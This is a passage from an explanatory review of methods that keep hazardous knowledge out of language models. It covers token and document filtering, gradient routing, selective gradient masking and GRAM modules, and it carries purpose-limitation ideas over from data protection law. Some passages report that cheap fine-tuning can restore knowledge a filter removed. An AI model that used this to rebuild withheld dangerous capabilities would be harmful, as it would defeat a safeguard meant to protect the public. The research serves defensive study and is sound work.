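| Word list, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did barely better than guessing, if at all. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of this test. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remain. The filtered models' general ability held up well. The rise of almost two points in the third row shouldn't be taken as a benefit of filtering, because nearly all of it comes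 from a single reading test.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had a language model rewrite papers on the forget domain to make them wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This did no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the forget domain. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

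O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model once it scored 50% on the public version of the test, to save compute for comparing filters. There was therefore fairly little specialist knowledge for a filter to keep out. The results show that a filter that needs little compute can keep a modest amount of specialist knowledge out of a medium-sized model with almost no loss of other abilities, but they don't show how much it would keep out of a model that could otherwise have become an expert.

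### Filtering single words

Deleting whole documents is wasteful when the unwanted part is a sentence or two. A page about growing vegetables without soil may mention food poisoning, and a document filter must either keep or delete the whole page. Short passages can also teach a model more than one might expect. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the scraps of French quoted in them.

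Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving related subjects, especially biology.

They compared two ways of filtering a token. In the first, loss masking, the model still reads a medical word but isn't trained to predict it. The model keeps the context for the rest of the sentence, but it may still learn something about the word by using it to predict the words that follow. In the second, a blank marker replaces each medical word, and the model isn't trained to predict the marker either. The model never sees the word, but it has to learn from sentences with missing words.

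Both versions need a label for every token, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from an existing language model, using a tool that breaks the model's representations down into thousands of features with recognisable subjects. They picked 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling a whole corpus this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels using the text on both sides of each token.

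The experiments used models of 521 million parameters and filters that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

They then trained models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and reported the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. This is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same prediction error on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7000 when they replaced tokens. In the second case, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

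A 7000-fold slowdown sounds more dramatic than the change in the model's predictions, because error falls slowly as compute grows. If each doubling of compute reduced the error by 3.4%, a 7000-fold slowdown would make the error about 55% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would make it just under 20% higher. The exact figure is also somewhat uncertain. Compute usually grows with roughly the square of model size in experiments like this, so the smallest unfiltered model would have used about a nine-hundredth of the compute of the largest. A slowdown of 7000 lies outside that range, so it probably depends on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the experiment. The figure also doesn't measure the compute needed to put the knowledge back, since fine-tuning on medical text takes far less compute than training a new model.

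Other tests also showed a large loss. The biggest filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions from two sets of medical exams, while their scores dropped at most slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. A separate language model graded their answers to health questions that people commonly search for. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models trained with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and document filtering had a milder effect.

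The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, which is encouraging for using filters on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

Even the best classifier in the experiments disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping more labels at random made filtering much less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most harm. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious. This worked in the experiments but somewhat reduced general performance. Larger models were less affected because they could learn what they needed from the remaining text.

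Developers want to find the words that most improve a model's medical skill, but those words may not all be about medicine. Even a classifier that perfectly identifies words about medicine could therefore miss some of them.

### Giving unwanted knowledge a place to go

The model learns from any text a filter misses as it would from any other training text. Gradient routing deals with missed text differently. The developer keeps the unwanted material in training, steers what the model learns from it into a chosen set of weights, and then deletes those weights.

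Training software adjusts a model's weights using a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied parts of the gradient by numbers that depended on the text, where one leaves learning unchanged and zero blocks it.

They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories. The forget domain was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. First they added extra nodes to some of the layers. During training, on selected words in the forest stories, they slowed or even reversed learning in the original nodes of those layers, so that most of the learning happened in the extra nodes. Finally they deleted the extra nodes and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

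Data filtering held up best against later retraining when every forest story had a label, but gradient routing removed more of the forest knowledge when some labels were missing. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as Cloud and colleagues routed more text.

They attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories teaches the extra nodes to predict forest stories. When the model then trains on an unlabelled forest story, those nodes are already active and predict the text fairly well, so the other weights have less left to learn. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's representations. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had never routed. A few good labels can therefore also capture related material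 that has no label.

A test on a model with 700 million parameters gave less clear results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 common words from biology and then deleted the weights that had received them. The model became much worse at the forget domain and even worse at general web text. A little retraining on general text repaired most of this damage. After they also retrained it on two documents from the forget domain, its error there was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. Routing had partly localised the forget-domain knowledge, but it had also localised a lot of other knowledge in the same weights.

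Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less damaging version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain and sort the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
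| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The harmless text in the second row prepares the model for this by training it to work without those weights. The earlier method blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights. Shilov and colleagues calculate the whole gradient normally, then discard the unwanted updates.

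They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that had trained on stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the weights they planned to keep. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After they deleted the reserved weights, its Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unmasked total. Filtering would have missed the unlabelled Spanish, so the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

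Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence of absorption here as well. They switched off all the masking and looked at which weights each language would change. Spanish text changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the others, even without masking to force this.

English and Spanish are unusually easy to tell apart, so Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They relied on Wikipedia's topic labels, which are imperfect, and many articles on other subjects contain some biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of ability in other subjects, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring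 subjects than the strictly filtered model.

The method slowed learning by as much as wasting 5 or 6% of the compute would. The filtered models finished slightly better at general subjects than an ordinary model, because they had used no compute on biology. A developer with accurate labels would do better to filter, but if the labels are patchy, using a few per cent more compute to catch what the filter misses looks worthwhile, at least in models of this size. These models were too small for tests of dangerous skills, and biology made up almost 4% of the text, which is probably far more than a truly dangerous subject would.

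### One training run for many users

Filtering virology out of the training data also makes the model less useful to virologists, and training a separate model for each group of users would be very expensive. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get the same result as separate models from a single training run.

GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of an ordinary model, one for each restricted subject. The original network, called the core, is always on. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both help predict the text. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on general text, training updates the core and occasionally also switches on and updates a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.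 After training, an operator switches on only the modules that a particular user is allowed.

Roland and colleagues let restricted text update the core because this makes the model better at the restricted subjects when their modules are on. It also leaves more of the restricted knowledge in the model when the modules are off, so the developer has to choose between better performance in the first case and less remaining knowledge in the second.

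They measure the results with a compute ratio, which works like the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model of the same size that trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it predicts the subject only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Ideally, the ratio would be 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for the others.

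On a collection of children's stories, with four of its 48 topics restricted, GRAM scored 0.94 on the general stories and 0.95 on restricted topics whose modules were on. Separately filtered models scored 0.96 on both. On stories about deadlines, a topic both methods were meant to exclude, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. Even the filtered model scored well above zero because training on other stories teaches most of what is needed to predict one about a deadline.

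They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, and restricted four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. Filtering needed five times the compute because it took five training runs to produce one model with none of the restricted subjects and four models with one each. GRAM can also switch its four modules on or off in any of 16 combinations, and switching on all four did not make the model worse at virology.

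Much of this is possible without gradient routing. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each restricted subject. This approach is simpler to build and matched GRAM on most measures, but it did worse when they switched on several add-ons together.

The methods differed much more when half of the training data had no labels. GRAM trains every module and the core on unlabelled text, while filtering has to treat that text as harmless. On unwanted subjects, the ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. This is the same advantage that Cloud and Shilov found, now in a larger model and on more realistic subjects, though the removal is still only partial.

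The ratio of 0.60, a slowdown of less than twofold, is not comparable to Rathi and Radford's figure of 7000. Roland and colleagues measure progress within one training run, while Rathi and Radford compare models of different sizes. The data on restricted subjects in the GRAM experiment was also only 1% of the size of the general data, so even the ordinary model had limited opportunity to learn those subjects.

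The gap widened with model size. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters that were meant to have knowledge of virology but of no other restricted subject. As the models grew, their ratio on the other restricted subjects fell, while their ratios on general text and virology stayed roughly steady. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering throughout. The gap probably widened because a small model improves on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which no filter prevents. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from knowledge specific to the subject. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, since the team trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion was out of line with the rest.

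GRAM lets a developer apply least privilege user by user, but it protects less against theft than filtering does. A developer who serves virologists through GRAM keeps the virology module on its computers, so someone who stole the complete set of weights would get it, whereas a filtered model contains no virology. A developer who wants to publish the model can delete the module first.

Nobody yet knows how well any of this would work in a leading model. Roland and colleagues judged their models by prediction error alone and haven't tested how later fine-tuning the models into assistants would affect the separation. They also acknowledge that developers may not want the extra complexity.

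### What developers do today

Filtering is already common. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists it as one of five current practices against extreme misuse, alongside post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also includes it among common ways to limit what a model can do. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use some "basic" filtering for safety.

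It is much harder to find out what that filtering involves. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had published about filtering harmful content. None gave precise details of what and how much they removed, how they found it or how they checked that the filter had worked. In an online post about the same research, O'Brien added that he hadn't seen much about filtering from open-source developers either. A developer can truthfully say that it filters its data whether it deletes a few notorious websites or screens every document with a classifier.

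There are good reasons for a developer to do less than the experiments suggest is possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the internet contains many languages and that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. A word list made from English scientific papers wouldn't catch the same material in Korean. Mistakes are also expensive to correct. A developer can adjust an output filter in an afternoon, but finding out whether a data filter worked requires training a model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as costly, slow and prone to error.

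Others worry about who decides what to leave out. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same methods could remove politically inconvenient facts. Filtering is harder to abuse than later controls because it requires the resources to train a whole model. But it also changes the model more deeply, and users can't recover a fact the model never learned unless they supply it themselves.

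The lack of detail about filtering matters most when developers publish their models' weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available for such models, but recommends combining it with others. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. The strength of that justification depends on the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that work with protein sequences instead of language. They found that filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at viruses, but that about $80 of computing time could reverse the effect. A developer who relies on filtering to justify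 a release should therefore publish what the filter removed and how the model scored on the filtered subject, both before and after attempts to teach it back.

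## The view that a stated purpose should set the limit

Under data protection law, an organisation has to say what it needs personal data for, and may then use only the data that this purpose requires. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI models. Developers would fix a model's purpose before training it, and everyone who used the model later would have to stay within that purpose. Filtering requires someone to identify the subjects a model should not know. With a purpose limit, nobody would have to list virology as a danger for a refund assistant, because the developer would have to explain why the assistant needs it.

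### The two principles in law

Purpose limitation and data minimisation are rules in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which became enforceable in May 2018. Under purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)), an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Even a list of film ratings can count, because researchers have identified people by matching such lists with public ones.

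These ideas come partly from the United States, where the Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973 held that people must be able to stop others from reusing information about them for a new purpose without their consent. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), the United States applied these principles seriously only to the government and credit reporting, while Europe applied them to nearly everyone. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 contained much of what is now in the GDPR, but its fines were so low that few companies complied.

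California has since moved closer to the European model. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of technical work on data minimisation by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, quotes the state's Civil Code alongside the GDPR. The Code requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of a consumer's personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose. This wording is slightly looser than the European "necessary". The duty falls on businesses, whereas the GDPR also covers public bodies.

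### The tests for necessity and reuse

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an online shop that wants to know its customers' dates of birth. A regulator would first check whether the shop's stated purpose is specific enough. "Improving user experience" is too vague, according to the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that advised on EU data protection before the GDPR. "Recommending products" would probably be specific enough. The regulator would then consider whether the data helps achieve that purpose. The paper concludes that a date of birth is unlikely to be relevant, unless the recommendations are based on astrology.

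The last step is to look for a less intrusive alternative. If the shop could get similarly good results with less personal data, the extra data isn't necessary. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) cites guidance from the European Data Protection Board that the limit covers how detailed the data is as well as how much there is. A wine shop might therefore be limited to confirming that a customer is an adult.

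Minimisation can require an organisation to collect more data, because a dataset isn't adequate if it contains too few people from some group to give accurate results about them.

Article 6(4) covers reuse for a new purpose when the organisation has neither the person's consent nor a specific law that allows it. The organisation must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. For example, according to *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021), a company that collects addresses for billing can't use them to recommend things near customers' homes. But organisations make this assessment themselves, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the criteria somewhat insubstantial and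 arbitrary.

The GDPR also treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose. Biega and Finck think the exception for statistics might cover the training of some models, since a model built from everyone's data resembles a statistical result. The exception would not cover using the model to make decisions about a particular person.

### Turning necessity into a number

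A programmer can't apply the necessity test until somebody defines "necessary" as a quantity. Biega and colleagues did so by tying the purpose to a measure of performance, such as the accuracy of film recommendations. Data is then unnecessary if the system does about as well without it. Under the first of their two definitions, the necessary data is the smallest number of ratings per user that keeps average quality within a chosen margin of what the system achieves with all the data. The second is stricter and requires quality to stay within the margin for every user.

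They tested both on about 2,500 users of the film site MovieLens. The system had complete data on 70% of them and only a few ratings from each of the rest. With 15 randomly chosen ratings from each of these remaining users, about a fifth of what it would otherwise have had, the typical error of one common algorithm rose from 0.818 to 0.828 stars. With a single rating from each, it rose to 0.876. A second algorithm's error rose more, from 0.915 to 0.963 with 15 ratings.

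These figures make minimisation look somewhat easier than it is. Three of the ten possible scores made up 61% of all ratings, so a system can predict ratings fairly well with almost no data about a person. Some individuals also had large losses that the averages don't show, so a developer who adopted the stricter definition would have to keep more data.

Another way to make the rule calculable is to use a learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the amount of training data. Suppose that after training on n people's records, a model's excess error, the part that more data could remove, is 40/√n percentage points. Doubling the data then reduces the error by

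40/√n − 40/√(2n) ≈ 11.7/√n

percentage points. The gain falls below 0.1 once n passes about 13,700, so a developer who requires at least 0.1 points from each doubling would stop there.

| Smallest gain that justifies doubling the data | Records at the stopping point | Excess error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | about 3,400 | 0.68 points |
| 0.1 points | about 13,700 | 0.34 points |
| 0.05 points | about 54,900 | 0.17 points |

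Halving the threshold quadruples the amount of data the developer may collect. The curve doesn't show which threshold is right, because that depends on how much a few mistakes matter compared with the privacy of thousands of people. A tenth of a percentage point is one decision in a thousand, which hardly matters for film recommendations but means a thousand wrong results in a screening programme for a million people.

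Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, built a stopping rule of this kind, but with a threshold on the gain from each extra rating instead of each doubling. A developer has to estimate the curve without first collecting all the data that would reveal it. The paper's software therefore collects a small batch, retrains the model, fits a curve to the results so far, and repeats until the slope falls below the threshold. It fits the curve in three pieces because models tend to perform poorly at first, then improve steadily, and finally gain almost nothing from more data. Shanmugam and colleagues argue that collecting more data in the last phase would be hard to justify as necessary.

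In one test on reviews of local businesses, the correct stopping point was 42% of the data. The proposed method stopped at 41% on average. The usual method, which fits a single curve, stopped at 62%, so a developer relying on it would have collected about 50% more data than the rule allowed.

The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of curve. In a version of the test where the software requested the ratings it was least certain about, the correct stopping point moved from 22% of the data to 75% when Shanmugam and colleagues cut the required gain to a fifth. They also point out that a company acting in bad faith could pick a type of model that needs a lot of personal data and truthfully say the data was necessary.

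Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, allow the answer to differ from person to person. They treat a dataset as a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, and look for the smallest number of cells that a developer could keep. In symbols, they minimise the number of cells kept, subject to

J(model trained on the kept cells) − J(model trained on every cell) ≤ α,

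where J is the average prediction error on the original data and α is the largest acceptable loss. Checking any choice of cells means training a model on it, so nobody can search all the possibilities, and Ganesh and colleagues compared several approximate methods. On the records of 11,162 bank customers, the best method could discard 81% of the cells for a 2% drop in accuracy, and 94% for a 5% drop.

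Their other results make it harder to say which data is necessary. They ran the same algorithm five times on the bank records, keeping a quarter of the cells each time, and no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than 26%. If overlap means the share of cells in one dataset that also appear in the other, random selection would give about the same figure. Many different quarters of the data were good enough, so the purpose determined roughly how much data the bank needed but not which data.

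Smaller datasets were not reliably more private, either. An attacker who had the original images of handwritten digits could still match nearly all of them to their minimised versions after about 80% of the data was removed. Ganesh and colleagues more than halved this risk, with the same loss of accuracy, by also steering the algorithm away from keeping the most distinctive attributes. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies a similar approach to software that looks for unusual events in video, and measures privacy leakage separately from performance.

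Staab and colleagues reviewed 13 families of techniques that limit data and found no standard method for evaluating them. Their survey also shows that training on less data can conflict with limiting what the model retains. Differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record can affect the model much, needs more data to reach the same accuracy. And if a developer uses fewer examples but trains for just as long, the model sees each example more often and is more likely to memorise it. A company could therefore comply with data minimisation and end up with more unnecessary memorisation in the model's weights.

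### From a purpose for data to a purpose for a model

Many critics think these principles don't work even for data, which is a reason to examine them before extending them to models. Biega and Finck quote scholars and politicians who argue that big data depends on reusing information for purposes nobody foresaw, and that purpose limitation will have to be abandoned. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops doubted that anyone who looked at the world could still claim that a principle of data minimisation exists.

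Biega and Finck reply that many systems could work with far less data. They cite diminishing returns from extra data in translation, image recognition, personalised search and recommendations, and note that discarding noisy data can even improve a model. In their view, the real obstacles are the lack of an agreed way to measure necessity, conflicts with fairness, the resources needed to remove personal data from trained models, and weak enforcement. This defence is convincing for systems with one measurable task, but less so for a model with thousands of possible tasks, some of which may depend on rare data.

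Biega and Finck are more critical of the duty to specify a purpose, which they think a company can meet through skilled legal drafting. A streaming service that gave its purpose as "improving user experience" would not meet the duty, but it very likely would if it wrote "provide personalized video recommendations" and did the same thing with the data. Regulators do sometimes object, as in 2014, when the Dutch authority ordered Google to stop relying on "the provision of the Google service" as a purpose. Biega and Finck consider the rule on compatible reuse a much stronger constraint, because a company that has committed itself to a specific purpose can't easily move to a different one.

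Training a model can break that commitment. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital that trains a model to recognise psychiatric illness from voice recordings. Patients volunteered the recordings to improve treatment, and nobody can identify them from the finished model. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on applicants' phone calls. The GDPR doesn't prevent the sale, because an anonymous model isn't personal data. The regulation does cover the insurer's analysis of each caller, but a caller who refuses consent may not get insurance.

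Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would close this gap with two rules. The first would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, to find out the dataset's original purpose and keep to it. The hospital could share its model with another clinic, but the insurer could not buy the model or train its own on the recordings.

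To enforce this, they propose that developers assess in advance what other people could do with a model, including uses the developers don't intend. If the assessment found high-risk uses, the developer would have to register the model with a public authority and wait for its decision before publishing the weights. The authority could instead require the developer to keep the model on its own computers and give access only to people whose purposes matched the registered one.

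Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's best argument for regulating the model itself concerns people who are not in the training data. Anyone who has the voice model can guess at the mental health of anyone whose voice they can record. The patients' rights over their own recordings don't protect those people, who would each struggle to prove that the model had harmed them. They conclude that the law should control who can possess and pass on such a model, as well as each use of it. The same reasoning applies to a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the potential victims have no connection to the training data and no chance to object beforehand.

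### What carries over to a safety rule

The GDPR protects people by limiting what organisations do with information about them, whereas a safety rule would limit what a model learns, whatever the data is about. A developer could therefore satisfy either rule while breaking the other. A virology paper contains hardly any personal data apart from its authors' names, so a developer could delete the names, satisfy Article 5(1)(c) and still train a model that is expert in virology. Conversely, a hospital could break the law by training on far more patient records than it needed, yet produce a model that is no use for making weapons.

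The stopping rules also limit data much more than they limit learning. In the example above, the excess error is 4 percentage points after 100 records and about a third of a point after 13,700. By the time the developer stops collecting, the model has learned nearly everything the data could teach it. That is a good outcome for privacy, but to keep a model ignorant of a subject, a developer would have to hold it near the start of the curve, where each extra document helps most. The few documents that a filter misses may therefore matter more than their number suggests. (Real learning curves often start with a flat stretch, so the first handful may teach the model very little.)

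The legal procedure is easier to apply to AI models than the calculations are. If a model has a definite job, its developer can specify the purpose before training. For the refund assistant, the company would write down that the model is to decide claims and answer customers' letters, and choose tests to measure how well it does both. If the company waited until after training, it could describe whatever the model turned out to be good at as its purpose. Having to choose tests also makes it harder to get around the limit with a broadly worded purpose, since nobody could work out what to measure from a phrase like "helping customers". Specifying a purpose is much harder for a model sold for any use.

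The burden of justification can carry over too, so the developer has to show that the model needs the material it trains on. The company could train small versions of the refund assistant with and without the virology papers, and keep the papers only if the model handled refunds noticeably worse without them. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering out dual-use biology barely reduced general ability, which suggests that the assistant would handle refunds about as well without the papers.

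Justifying an entire training set this way would be much harder. Testing every subject separately would take many training runs, and the results could mislead. Ganesh and colleagues found that many different selections from the same data were good enough, which implies that one part can often make up for the loss of another. Each of a hundred subjects might therefore look unnecessary on its own, even though a model trained on none of them could barely write a letter. A developer would have to test large groups of subjects together and decide in advance how much performance to give up.

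Reviewing a model before it is reused may be the most useful part. If a pharmaceutical company wanted to adapt the refund assistant for its laboratory, a reviewer could apply something like the Article 6(4) test and consider how far the new purpose is from the old one, who could be harmed, and what safeguards the company has. For a safety rule, the reviewer would have to consider harm to anyone, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose, not only to the people in the training data. Both a change of user and further training would need a review, since fine-tuning can give a model skills that its first developer deliberately left out.

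Such a review depends on people asking for permission. A thief wouldn't ask, and someone who downloaded a published copy might not either. A stated purpose makes a stolen model safer only if the developer also used that purpose to decide what the model would learn.

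## The view that models should learn broadly and be limited in use

Some researchers would let the refund assistant learn virology along with everything else, then control what customers can get from it. Besides refusal training, developers can use an output classifier, a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks those on a restricted subject. They can also set up tiered access, which lets verified users, such as staff at a vaccine laboratory, get answers that the public can't.

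Few people defend this whole position. Most of its support comes from researchers who argue for one part of it, and several of them would also filter some data.

### Broad training for narrow jobs

A model may do a narrow job better if it has also learned many other things. To test this, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, divided a public collection of text into nine groups by source. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole collection and nine more that each had a different group left out. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and compared their performance on 27 sets of questions.

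Leaving biomedical papers out of the training text reduced scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, but leaving out a general scrape of the web reduced them by almost as much, 4.6%. On academic questions, removing the web scrape lowered scores by 5.9%, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. The web scrape was the largest group, at 27% of the text, so its size explains some of this. But books made up only 7%, and removing them reduced average scores by more than removing the biomedical papers, which made up 15%. The individual figures are noisy (leaving out Wikipedia improved one group of scores by 7.2%), but the pattern led Longpre and colleagues to recommend including even sources that seem to have little to do with the job.

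Newer comparisons also tend to favour general models when a task requires reasoning. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can interpret visual evidence from experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a general model of about a trillion parameters scored 78.14 on a task about protein fluorescence, while a specialised biology model trained on the same biological data scored 2.57. However, the general model was also larger and had learned from a more fluently written version of the data, so the result doesn't show how much its breadth helped.

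Medicine offers closer comparisons, because many medical models are general models with extra training. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on text from clinical practice, found that most medical versions did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and to training data drawn mainly from journal articles instead of patient records. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical papers, some medical models scored about the same as the models they came from, and several scored lower. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that only one medical model, MedGemma-27B, did about as well as the best general ones. It notes that the models differed in age and scale, so the comparison can't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

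Specialised models do better when cost matters, or when the task is mostly recall or sorting. On 3,076 medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026), MedGemma-27B beat two larger general models. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma outperformed nearly all the general models at distinguishing specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on management plans, well behind the best general model. Similarly, in *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), a model built to choose among fixed answers came first on two knowledge tests but scored below all 19 general models on a test of mathematical reasoning.

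Local data can matter more than size or breadth. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with only 0.1 billion parameters sorted patients' requests better than a general model with 7 billion, though only the smaller model had trained on the hospital's own data. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Sangwon and colleagues (2025) argue that operational decisions in hospitals need specialised knowledge that general text may not provide, so they pretrained their own models partly on hospital records.

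These successes are weak evidence for data minimisation, because most of the specialised models learned broadly first. Jiang and colleagues collected 707 billion tokens for pretraining, 627 billion of them from the internet. MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3, a general model, and *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma lost only a little of Gemma's general ability. The hospital's sorting model comes closest to a minimal model, but it can't write a reply to a patient.

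The evidence is therefore a good reason to train a model on more than material about its job, but a much weaker reason to keep virology in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out only a few per cent of documents, a far smaller loss than a general scrape of the web, and their models' general ability barely changed.

### Learning about harm in order to avoid it

A model that has never seen an insult may not recognise one. Longpre and colleagues tested this by using a classifier to score web documents for toxicity (insults, threats and obscenity) and removing those that scored above various thresholds. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. The models best at identifying it were trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed.

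The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the text and reduced average scores on ordinary question answering by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the models had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing 27% of the text for low quality raised scores by 1.2%, while removing 24% for toxicity reduced them by 2.0%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked at what happens when developers correct a model after pretraining. They suspected that toxic text would make the correction easier because of how models store concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It has more concepts than numbers, so some directions overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs others. Li and colleagues measured a concept's entanglement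 as

max |v · w|,

where v is the concept's direction, w is the direction of any other concept, and both have length 1. The result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and 4 numbers to represent them, a concept that was rare in the training data became less entangled as they added examples of it.

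They then trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained two models at each 4chan share from 0 to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. One of their corrections was steering, which shifts the model's representations away from toxicity as it writes. Steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and toxicity rose again at higher shares.

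The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts that include hostile remarks about minorities.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
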